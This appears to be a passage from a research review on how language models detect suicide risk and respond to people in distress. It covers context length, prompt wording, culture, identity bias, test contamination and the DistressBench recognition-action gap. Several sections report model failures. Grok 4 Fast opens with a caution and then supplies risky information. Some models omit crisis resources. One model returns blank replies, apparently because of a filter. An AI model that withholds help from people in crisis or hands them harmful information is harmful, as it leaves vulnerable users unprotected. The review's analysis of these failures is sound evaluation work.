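mpathic's press release *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that models often recognised distress even when the risk was not explicit, but Danielle Schlosser, one of the company's founders, told Axios that almost all of them "struggled with more nuanced risk signals". Both statements could be true, but neither comes with separate scores for explicit and subtle cases, so the size of the gap is unclear.

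mpathic has a financial interest in the result too. AI labs pay it to improve how their models behave in high-risk conversations, and it discloses that it works with several labs whose models it may have tested. A finding that the models are good but need more work suits both its customers and its own sales. The conclusion is still plausible, since Li and colleagues found a similar weakness using other methods and older models. It just needs confirmation from someone with less at stake.

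### What the surrounding messages add

Alarming words can also be harmless. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) proposes a detection system in which a language model records whether the wording is metaphorical or exaggerated. Sometimes a reader can tell only from the rest of the conversation. In one Chinese group chat, a user wrote explicitly about dying, but experts rated the risk as low because a friend's reply made clear that the user had just lost a game.

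That example comes from *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026), a study of 20 public Telegram groups where people discuss suicide in Chinese. The researchers compiled 3,508 words and phrases that can signal risk, more than a third of them indirect, such as slang and euphemisms. Whenever a message contained one, a program collected the messages before and after it, stopping at a five-minute gap, 30 messages or an hour of conversation. It also retrieved earlier messages that people were replying to. This produced 13,312 segments with an average of 19 messages from four or five people.

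Each segment has one of six labels adapted from the Columbia scale. In an analysis with a shorter list of 442 checked signal words, 38% of the high-risk segments contained only indirect signal words. A filter for explicit words would have missed these segments.

Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 language models, using prompts with three worked examples for each label. They then repeated the test with only the message that had triggered the search. The table gives macro F1 in per cent for some of the models.

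| Model | Whole segment | Triggering message only |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 83.2 | 74.4 |

Of the 44 models in the paper's full list, 37 did worse without the surrounding messages and seven did better, but the median change was a loss of only about 3 points. The paper calls context essential, which is too strong for most of these results. The loss may be small partly because the program picked messages for their signal words, so the triggering message already contains much of the evidence.

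The labelling method may also hide part of the benefit. Three graduate students in psychology labelled an initial set, and the researchers also used votes from 17 open-weight language models. Training and testing excluded the 36% of voted segments on which fewer than two-thirds of the models agreed. Conversations whose meaning depends on a subtle exchange are probably overrepresented among the excluded segments.

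Fine-tuning made the benefit of context larger and more consistent. All seven fine-tuned models did better with the whole segment than with the single message, by 3 to 9 points. A model may need to learn how people in these groups talk before it can make good use of the messages around the triggering one.

Six models had similar overall accuracy, between 71% and 76%, but differed widely on the most urgent cases, recognising from 45% to 82% of the segments about a suicide attempt. DeepSeek-R1 was the best on attempts but recognised only half of the segments that expressed depression without suicidal thoughts.

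In another experiment, the models received only the first part of each conversation, starting with 30% of it. They could already identify most harmless segments, but they recognised attempts poorly until they had most of the messages. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the signs of an attempt often appear late. But the design exaggerates the effect. The program built each segment outwards from the triggering message, so the first 30% will often end before that message. Still, the result shows that a system monitoring a live chat has to keep revising its judgement.

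### The same statement, 200 turns later

A longer conversation history gives a model more evidence but can also make its judgments less accurate. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed explanations: models can overlook information in the middle of a long input, lose accuracy because of irrelevant text, or stick to an answer they gave too early. In *MindEval* (2025), every system tested gave considerably worse mental health support when simulated conversations grew from 20 turns to 40. That test rated support in general and did not measure whether a model noticed suicidal thoughts.

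Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues tested recognition directly in a preregistered study, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, published in July 2026. They took 400 short statements that clinicians had validated, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, and inserted them into five real psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians answered the same yes-or-no question about suicidal ideation. The full benchmark took 1.4 million model responses.

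F1 fell as conversations got longer in every family of models. Larger and newer models scored higher, but their scores fell too. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

If half of the 400 statements expressed suicidal thoughts, a reader who missed 28 of those 200 and wrongly flagged 28 of the others would have an F1 of 0.86. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67, so the useful range of scores starts well above zero.

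The researchers also tested the 12 best models in longer conversations, of up to 1,500 turns, and varied what came before the statement. The content and direction of the preceding conversation, rather than its length alone, explained the changes in F1. This fits *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which had described the evidence on length itself as scant six months earlier. F1 fell most when the preceding conversation was adversarial, and repeating the instructions recovered a median of only 38% of that loss.

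Repeating the instructions worked much better in the therapy transcripts. It raised F1 by a median of 0.12 and recovered a median of 89% of the loss, which implies that F1 had fallen by roughly 0.13. Since a reminder restored most of the performance, the models could evidently still recognise suicidal statements after a long conversation, but no longer applied their instructions as reliably.

This suggests some inexpensive precautions. A chatbot's operator could repeat the safety instructions at intervals, or have a separate copy of the model check each new message with fresh instructions and a short stretch of the conversation. The group-chat results support including that stretch, because some messages change meaning without it.

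### Unstable, or better than the clinicians?

Kalinich and colleagues found that models got worse as a conversation went on, but the best of them still beat the clinicians.

If a clinic wants a second reader to mark statements in long transcripts that suggest suicidal thoughts, it needs a reader who is accurate at 200 turns. A model whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.90 by then is still more accurate than a person who stays at 0.86, so the drop is no reason to choose the person.

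The decline matters more to a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe. A test with single messages will overestimate the chatbot's performance later in a conversation, and subtracting a fixed amount won't correct for this, because the loss depends on what people have been talking about. The favourable comparison also doesn't cover every model, since only nine of the 49 were proprietary. A company that runs a small open model can't assume its model would beat a clinician at any point in a conversation.

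*Is Length Really A Liability?* cites an average of 16 consecutive turns, so a conversation of 200 turns is unusual. But someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a divorce could reach that length within a week or two, and people in distress may be more likely than most to have conversations this long.

F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake increased. With 200 suicidal and 200 other statements, a model that missed 60 of the suicidal ones and raised no false alarms would score 0.82, as would a model that caught all 200 but wrongly flagged 86 of the others. The first model's mistakes would leave 60 people without help, while the second's would lead to 86 people being asked an unnecessary question.

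The clinicians' stability is less impressive than it sounds, because each statement kept its label wherever the researchers inserted it. A clinician could skip the preceding 200 turns and still judge the statement just as well. The study therefore measures whether a reader can resist distraction, while *SuiChat-CN* tests whether a reader can use the surrounding messages. A model could be good at one and not the other.

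The clinicians' average of 0.86 is also only a rough estimate of how the profession would do, because there were just eight of them. Some of their "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the other clinicians who had validated the statements.

The task also leaves out most of what a clinician does with a worrying remark. A therapist who heard about the dog could ask why the patient was giving it away, and would know whether the patient had mentioned moving. They might notice that someone who had been agitated for weeks had suddenly become calm. They could agree with the patient on what to do if the thoughts got worse, and phone two days later. In the study, both clinicians and models had to answer yes or no without asking anything. A fairer test of clinical skill would let both ask questions, then score what they found out and what they did about it.

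### Support across many sessions

Many people return to the same chatbot for months, and some assistants store facts about them between conversations. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, November 2026) examines what such an assistant does in the weeks after someone discloses a crisis. It tests recognition of a crisis only indirectly, because the simulated users disclose it themselves.

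The researchers started with chatbot histories donated by 22 people, each covering at least six months. They paired each history with 72 combinations of tone and health knowledge to produce 1,584 simulated users. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 played the users, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 played the assistant. Each pair had 60 sessions, mostly about everyday subjects. Except in a control version, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. In one version the user never mentioned the crisis again, and in another they came back to it one to three times. There were 14,256 simulations in total.

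Language models then judged whether the assistant's advice suited the user's stage of recovery, using criteria the researchers developed with three mental health professionals. Advice was premature if, for example, it proposed long-term therapy goals to someone who was still overwhelmed, and lagging if it offered breathing exercises to someone who had asked for a long-term plan. Excluding moments of acute crisis, 7.4% of the advice was premature in conversations about the crisis, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common, at 18%, when the user became distressed again and then withdrew.

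In one variation, which resembles implicit ideation, the user claims to be fine but shows signs of lingering distress. When the original crisis had involved suicidal thoughts, only 0.2% of the assistant's advice in these conversations was premature. Across all three types of crisis, this variation had the best-timed advice. But good timing doesn't show that the assistant noticed the distress and held back, because it may simply have believed the user.

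Clearly unhelpful behaviour appeared in about 2% of sessions. When the user didn't bring up a suicidal crisis again, 59% of the sessions assessed lacked support that the clinicians expected the assistant to give after the crisis, compared with 31% when the user did return to it. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. A test that scored only its reply to the first disclosure would have missed these omissions.

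The results cover one mid-sized assistant model, and all the simulated users derive from 22 people, so the users vary much less than their number suggests. Min and colleagues therefore averaged each person's timing results before comparing conditions. They also don't assume that more follow-up is always better. An assistant that asks about a past crisis could help prevent a relapse, but it could also remind someone of an experience they had chosen not to discuss again.

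## How wording, language and the writer's identity change the answer

A model can judge the same statement differently after a long conversation, when the instructions are reworded, or when it is asked again. Ideally, its answer would change only for reasons relevant to the label. Culture can be relevant because the same event can cause different feelings in two cultures, and when it does, a model that gives one answer for both will be wrong about one of them.

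### Rewording the instructions

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested models on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch that Kim, a psychiatrist, had sorted into four grades, from no clear personal risk to an attempt or acute crisis. They tried three prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its macro F1 score was 50.8% with a standard clinical prompt, 52.6% with one that added "when in doubt, classify higher", and 51.2% with one that put more emphasis on signs of urgency and on protective factors.

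Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the wording has only a modest effect. However, the scores are averages over all the posts, and each version graded just over half of them correctly, so two versions with equal scores could be right about largely different posts. The cautious version was also better at separating the two higher grades from the two lower ones, with an F1 of 81.8% against 77.6% for the standard version. That difference would matter to a service that contacts everyone in the top two grades. All three versions defined the grades in detail, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with a one-line request.

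Asking for reasoning made a much bigger difference. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write a brief rationale before each grade, its macro F1 fell from 56.2% to 43.5%. On 405 single-sentence statements written by clinicians, the same request raised its accuracy from 72.1% to 76.5%. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps with an ambiguous sentence but leads the model away from the definitions in a long, rambling post. A prompt chosen for its results on short test sentences could do worse on real posts.

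Irrelevant details can matter too. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models estimate the risk of hospitalisation for 50 invented patients. Each profile started with 15 relevant details, such as a diagnosis. The researchers then added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour, in batches of five. They used four prompt styles and repeated every estimate five times.

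In half of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, the estimates moved significantly further from the originals as irrelevant details accumulated, by the paper's corrected threshold. This happened with every prompt for GPT-4o mini and with none for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Estimates were least stable with a "logical" prompt, which may have led models to give every detail some weight, and most stable when models were asked for a clinical expert's judgement.

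The paper also reports that the first five details caused the largest shift, and concludes that even a little irrelevant information can alter the results. The evidence for this is weaker, because Panda and colleagues measured the absolute difference from the original estimate, which starts at zero and becomes positive with any random variation. If single estimates vary with a standard deviation of one point, two averages of five runs each on an identical profile will differ by about half a point on average. Running the original profiles a second time would have shown how much of the first jump was noise. Some of the added details, such as exercise and relationship status, also aren't clearly irrelevant, since a psychiatrist might well ask about them.

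### Asking the same question again

Models that run on a company's servers give varying answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, a setting at which they should always pick the most likely next word. *MEME* (2026), a test of AI memory systems, attributes this to rounding errors that depend on which requests the computer processes together, to how the model routes text among its internal parts, and to differences between machines.

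How much a model's labels vary between runs depends on the task and the model. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), GPT-4 and GPT-4o repeatedly labelled texts for distorted habits of thought. Agreement between runs was measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters. At a temperature of 0.5, it was 0.78 for GPT-4 and about 0.63 for GPT-4o. At 0.7, GPT-4o's agreement fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports agreement of 0.99, on a similar measure, when a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts for empathy twice. A review, *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis* (2025), adds that longer answers tend to vary more.

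Models change their answers between runs most often on texts that people also disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), seven open models labelled the same texts ten times at a temperature of 1. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that human readers disagreed about and 11% of those they agreed on. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which is about grading written answers, similarly found that a model that gives probabilities changed its verdict between runs only when its average probability was within 10 percentage points of 50%.

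A changing answer is therefore a useful sign that a text is borderline, but a stable answer is much weaker evidence that the text is clear. Some models hardly ever change their answers, even on ambiguous texts. Qwen2.5-14B gave the same label all ten times to 94% of the texts that human readers disagreed about.

A company can also update the model behind a product name without telling users, and researchers can easily fail to record which version they tested. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version of one model in its main runs and didn't log which version responded. A separate check that day found the same version throughout.

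On the posts that Kim graded, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 had almost the same macro F1 (50.9% and 50.5%), but their F1 scores for separating the top two grades from the bottom two were 72.4% and 78.9%. If a supplier replaced one with the other, a clinic that checked only macro F1 might not notice that the model was flagging different people. Regularly rerunning a fixed set of labelled texts, and checking individual answers as well as averages, would catch such a change.

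### Tests that a model may have seen before

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data included a test, sometimes with the answers. If a model has memorized a share *m* of the labels and has an accuracy of *a* on the rest, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. A model with a real accuracy of 80% would score 82% if it had memorized a tenth of the labels. The conclusions of many published comparisons depend on differences of that size.

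Researchers who have the training data can search it for passages from the test. Those who don't can give a model the first half of a post and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word, though a model can memorize a post without memorizing its label. They can also compare accuracy on posts written before and after the model's training ended, though the newer posts may be harder.

Another method is to change details that shouldn't affect the answer. Li and colleagues' survey of psychological measurement describes research in which many open models failed slightly altered versions of tasks that require working out what someone else believes. The models may have memorised the original tasks, or their reasoning may be fragile, so these failures don't prove contamination.

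Scores on the older sentiment and emotion datasets are too low for the models to have memorised the labels wholesale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below 85% on tweets from Sentiment140, whereas a model that remembered every label would have scored close to 100%. The two small models that Choi and Weber tested in 2026 matched fewer than one in five GoEmotions labels, although the dataset had been public since 2020. Partial memorisation could still have added a few points to other models' scores.

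In Reddit datasets labelled by forum, each post's label is the forum's name, which appears on the same web page as the post. A model trained on Reddit pages could therefore have learned the labels without seeing the dataset.

Krishnan and colleagues collected their posts in May 2026, so older models such as GPT-4o can't have memorised the psychiatrist's grades. GPT-4o got 51% of them right, while ChatGPT got 93% on forum labels in 2023. The gap doesn't measure contamination, because choosing among four grades is also much harder than telling two kinds of forum apart.

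### Languages with less training data

In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025) tested five models from 2023 on tweets about public services in English, Sepedi and Setswana. Sepedi and Setswana are South African languages with roughly five to seven million native speakers each. All five models scored higher in both than in English, although models are trained on far more English text. GPT-4's F1 was 95.3% in both Sepedi and Setswana and 94.1% in English.

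Abdulmumin and colleagues tested GPT-5, a much newer model, on other Setswana tweets with the same three labels. Its macro F1 was only 62.2%, even with examples. The two papers may have calculated F1 differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. The choice of tweets and the annotators' decisions, especially about what counts as neutral, probably matter more than the language. Scores in one language and comparisons between languages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the texts were.

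### When the right answer depends on culture

A scene with white lanterns suggests mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a test from such cases in *Tears or Cheers?*. It has 1,166 written scenarios, each translated into seven languages, and a smaller set with pictures. At least five native speakers of each language chose the likely emotion from 14 options, and the majority answer became the label for that language. The table shows the percentage of written scenarios that each of four models, out of the 17 tested, got right in five of the languages.

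| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Swahili | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 | 33.6 | 47.5 | 38.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 53.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55.2 | 52.9 | 43.2 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 44.6 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 43.0 |

No model reached an average of 50% across the languages it supported. But these scores understate everyday performance, because the researchers kept only scenarios for which three models' answers differed between languages. Two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also tested. A scenario could pass this filter because the cultures differ or because the models misread it in one language. Individual native speakers wouldn't always match the majority either. The gap between English and Japanese is more informative than the overall scores, since every language has the same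 scenarios.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce cultural differences in how people express emotions. In a survey, 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that assert the self, such as pride and anger, while Latin Americans gave higher ratings to those that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. Six models then answered the same questions in the role of someone from the United States, Mexico or Chile.

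All six models portrayed the European American as expressing the connecting emotions more strongly, the opposite of what the survey found. This is surprising because American culture is well represented in the training data. The models were playing a role rather than judging a text, so the result is only indirect evidence about affective computing. But a model with an inaccurate baseline for what is normal could rate an ordinary expression of pride as unusually strong.

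The models' answers were also too uniform. The researchers calculated how many points of the six-point scale each group effectively used by taking the exponential of the entropy of its answers. A group that used three points equally often and ignored the rest would score 3. The averages were 4.9 to 5.3 for people and 2.8 to 3.3 for models. Raising the temperature didn't reliably make the models' answers more accurate.

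Changing the form of the question changed the result for every model. In the survey, Latin Americans were more expressive overall. Only Mistral and Qwen reproduced this when the models rated each emotion separately. When the models had to choose which of two people would express an emotion more strongly, the other four got it right and Mistral and Qwen got it wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues present the forced choice as an improvement, and it was for most of the models, but nobody could have known in advance which ones it would help.

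Instructions in English often worked better than instructions in the local language. All six models matched the survey better when the researchers questioned the Mexican and Chilean characters in English instead of Spanish. On Dai and colleagues' Japanese picture scenarios, Gemma 3 scored 44% with English instructions and 30% with Japanese ones. Mabokela and colleagues found that English gave GPT-4 a much smaller advantage, 1.0% to 1.5% in F1. These last two results concern the language of the instructions, so they aren't evidence that translating people's own words into English would help. Developers can easily test which instruction language works better for their own task.

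### Depression in Black and White Americans' posts

A model can be less accurate for one group because it misreads that group's writing, or because the writing contains fewer signs of what the model is meant to detect. Both problems can produce the same error rates, but a better model would help only with the first.

For *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues collected Facebook posts from 868 people in the United States, half Black and half White, matched by age and gender. The participants also filled in a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers trained models on each group's posts and tested them on both groups. The table gives the correlations between predicted and self-reported depression for models that used word counts and topics.

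| Training posts | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| From White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| From Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With a correlation of 0.39, a model would correctly pick the more depressed of two people about 63% of the time. With 0.13, it would do so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. One reason for the gap was that White participants with more severe depression used "I" and similar words more, while Black participants used these words about equally at every level of depression. Black participants also used them more overall, so a model that treats "I" as a warning sign would tend to overrate depression in Black writers without being able to tell from the word which of them were depressed.

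Training on Black participants' own posts didn't help, which suggests that the problem wasn't simply that they expressed depression in different words. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice.

De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting is a more likely cause, because Facebook posts are public and people who face prejudice have more reason to keep their distress private. Research cited in *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* found text messages more useful than Twitter posts for detecting depression, which supports the general idea that the setting matters. If De Freitas is right, the same people's private messages might reveal much more of their distress.

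Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, criticises the models instead. The researchers had counted words and also used BERT, an early language model, without fine-tuning it, which often gives weaker results. Wang also finds it suspicious that models trained on Black participants' posts did better on White participants (0.20) than on Black ones (0.13). But with about 434 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, unlike the gap between 0.39 and 0.13. The difference would also make sense if White participants' public posts contained clearer signs of depression.

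Neither critic tested an alternative. Repeating the experiment on both public posts and private messages with a current general-purpose model would show whether the gap comes from the method or the setting.

### Changing only the stated identity

Another kind of test keeps the text the same and changes only who supposedly wrote it. *HALF* (2025) describes a test for suicide risk in which a language model removes clues to the writer's identity from each post, and the researchers create 18 versions with different combinations of gender, ethnicity and age group. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which deals with emergency departments, separates the effects of name and gender by changing only the patient's name, changing only the gender, or removing both. It leaves out conditions such as pregnancy, where a patient's sex is medically relevant.

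Answers vary between runs anyway, so researchers have to compare any effect of wording, language or identity with that noise. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a paper on simulated survey respondents, repeated runs with the same identity produced an average standardised difference of about 0.09 in samples of 100. A smaller difference after a change of gender could therefore be noise.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that OLMo-7B, a small open model, rated women's risk of depression 3.5% higher than men's and Black patients' risk 8.25% higher than White patients', averaged over four prompts. Gender is relevant to an estimate of risk because depression is more common among women, but it matters much less when judging whether a particular message sounds sad. Only data on who actually becomes depressed can show whether a difference in estimated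 risk is justified.

These tests can also miss serious problems, because they change the identity label but not the writer's dialect or choice of subject. A model could treat every label identically and still be far less accurate for one group, as the Facebook models were. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) cautions that results with an explicit label, such as "a 40-year-old woman", may not apply when identity is only implied.

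### What the proposed remedies changed

Adding worked examples to the prompt clearly improved grading of the r/SuicideWatch posts, but only to a limited extent. With 32 examples, the average error fell from 0.53 to 0.44 grades, while macro F1 rose only from 55.5% to 56.7%. The examples mostly moved wrong grades closer to the right ones.

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote over five independent runs is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting can't correct a mistake that a model usually makes, such as missing suicide plans, as Mixtral did in the German crisis transcripts.

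A vote among different models can help if they make different mistakes. Krishnan and colleagues combined three models and got a macro F1 of 54.2%, above the three models' average of 52.0% but below the 56.2% of Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. Mabokela and colleagues report a much larger benefit, with error rates of 8% to 13% for individual models and 0.5% for a vote among five. Even if the five models' mistakes were unrelated, three or more would be wrong on about 1% of the tweets. Models tend to get the same tweets wrong, so 0.5% is hard to believe. It is also hard to reconcile with the F1 of 97.5% they report for the same vote.

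Local data helps when it contains information that a model lacks. A specialist model trained on labelled Turkish reviews learned how annotators used "neutral", but the depression models did not learn to recognise depression in Black participants from other Black participants' Facebook posts.

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores after it has produced them. For most of the general-purpose models that Inoshita and colleagues tested, it brought the spread of emotion labels slightly closer to that of human readers. It could also remove a consistent gap between groups if researchers had questionnaire scores from both. For example, GPT-4 tends to underrate older people's conscientiousness more than younger people's. But shifting or stretching the scores within a group doesn't change their order, so the correlation for Black participants would still be 0.13.

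## Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A classifier only has to label a message, but a chatbot has to answer the person who wrote it. Suppose someone types, "I've written to everyone except my sister. Can you help me word the last one?" A model might well flag this message if asked whether it suggests suicidal thoughts, but in a conversation, where nobody asks that question, the same model might simply help with the letter. A detection score measures how often a model labels messages correctly when asked, so a high score doesn't show that the chatbot is safe to talk to.

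### Labelling, judging and replying

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested some of the same models on both labelling messages and replying to them. Three models and four experts sorted 206 messages into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal ideation and self-harm, or "no crisis". GPT-4o mini agreed most with the experts, with an average kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.55 among the experts themselves.

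Five models then replied to 2,046 other messages, without instructions or earlier conversation. A judge scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-4o mini, the best classifier, had the lowest average, 4.55. GPT-5 nano, which had labelled messages almost as well (kappa 0.63), had the highest, 4.94.

Those averages look good partly because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. On messages expressing suicidal ideation, GPT-4o mini averaged only 3.67. It often apologised that it couldn't provide the help the person needed, then suggested a professional. Grok 4 Fast had a more dangerous weakness with messages about self-harm. The judge gave the lowest score to 17.5% of its replies to those messages, compared with 2.8% of its replies overall.

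All five models had trouble when someone asked for risky information without saying why. Models sometimes gave factual answers to messages that a model could label as a crisis. Grok 4 Fast often started with a caution and then supplied the information.

Judging someone else's reply is a separate skill. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave three models a questionnaire used to train mental health professionals. It has 24 remarks by imaginary patients, each followed by two possible replies to rate from −3 to +3. The score adds up the differences between a model's ratings and experts' ratings, so lower is better.

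In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. In an earlier study, counsellors with master's degrees scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after. All three models rated the replies too high, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average. These models are now old, and they may have seen the questionnaire in their training data because it dates from 1997. McBain and colleagues caution that rating replies is not the same as talking to someone in distress.

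### What DistressBench asks of a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) scored chatbots' replies against what clinicians wanted in each conversation. The researchers work at Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations, which cover 23 kinds of situation, including suicide planning, grief, psychosis and eating disorders. There is a single user message in 299 of the conversations, and nearly all the rest have three.

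Each conversation has 6 to 20 criteria for a good reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of them from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its drafts and added 1,731 criteria, for a final total of 6,901. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is

Σ*wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, in a simplified case, that naming a crisis line has a weight of 18, acknowledging the person's pain 12, and stating that the chatbot isn't a clinician 2. A reply that does everything except name a crisis line scores 14 out of 32, or 44%.

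Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged whether each reply met each criterion, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers chose this panel from 455 possible combinations by comparing the panels' verdicts with those of three clinicians on replies to 75 of the conversations. The panel's average kappa with a clinician was 0.73, compared with 0.64 between clinicians. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so the higher kappa doesn't mean the panel is more expert than the clinicians.

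The researchers ran 25 models three times each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. The ideal answers the clinicians wrote scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote. The table gives the weighted percentage of criteria met for each of the seven types.

| Criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2 | 99.2 |
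| Avoids harmful content | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Shows compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Identifies the distress | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Gives suitable crisis resources | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| Offers steps to reduce distress (de-escalation) | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| States that it isn't a clinician | 8.3 | 84.6 |

The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying distress but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. It did best on criteria that only require a reply to avoid something, so most of these models would score nearly perfectly on a test that checked only for harmful content. The very low score for disclaimers matters less because disclaimers account for only about 5% of the total weight.

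Models also performed about the same however immediate the danger was. Scores averaged 70.5% when the user was thinking about self-harm or suicide, 70.0% when they were planning it and 71.9% when they were acting on it.

### The recognition-action gap

Rein and colleagues define the recognition-action gap as a conditional probability:

*G* = P(the reply misses at least one resource criterion | it meets every identification criterion)

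Across all the models, 36,337 replies met every identification criterion, but 12,824 of those (35.3%) missed at least one resource criterion. This share was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

"Action" here includes only resource criteria, such as naming a particular crisis service or taking a safety step. It excludes de-escalation, where the models did much worse.

Recognition also has a narrow meaning here, because the researchers inferred it from the replies and never asked the models to classify the messages. If a model would have labelled the message about the sister correctly but just helped with the letter, its reply would fail the identification criteria and be left out of the calculation. About a third of all replies failed these criteria, and some of them may have come from models that could have recognised the crisis if asked.

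A model can also miss a required step often even if it usually meets each criterion. If a conversation has two resource criteria and a model meets each 80% of the time, independently, it will miss at least one in 36% of cases. But this doesn't explain most of the gap, because 62% of the replies that make up the gap met none of their resource criteria.

Even so, most of these people would have received some help. The researchers used a language model to find offers of help in 200 conversations from the gap, and checked every quotation it cited.

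| Help offered | Share of gap conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route to human help at all | 5.5% |

The typical failure was therefore incomplete or generic advice, such as "talk to someone you trust" when the clinician wanted the person to call a crisis line that night. If the model offered no route to help in 5.5% of gap conversations, those make up about 2% of all the conversations in which it recognised the crisis.

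The scoring rule accounts for some of the missing help, because the judges scored only the final reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had suggested a source of help earlier but didn't repeat it. A person who received a crisis number two messages ago may not need it again, though repeating it is easy.

### Why models leave things out

To test whether the models could tell what was missing, Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own replies that had failed a criterion and a clinician's reply that met it, without identifying either. The models could usually pick the clinician's reply when given the criterion, but they usually chose their own when asked only which message was better to send.

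Cases of this kind made up 85% of the lost weight in the experiment, while cases in which a model couldn't tell the replies apart made up 4%. Style explains part of the preference. The models chose the clinician's reply 10% of the time, but another model's reply that met the criterion 34% of the time. The experiment doesn't show why a model left something out of its original reply, but it suggests that most omissions aren't due to misunderstanding what the clinicians wanted.

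Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in up to 7.5% of runs, apparently because of a filter. This happened in 34% of runs where the user grew increasingly agitated, but in less than 1% of runs about planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. A benchmark that counts refusals as safe would also score these blank replies as safe.

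### Giving a model a label or giving it guidance

A model that fails to detect the danger should do better when told about it, while one that detects the danger but replies badly needs instructions on how to reply. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) compared these remedies on eight models, using social media posts from three collections.

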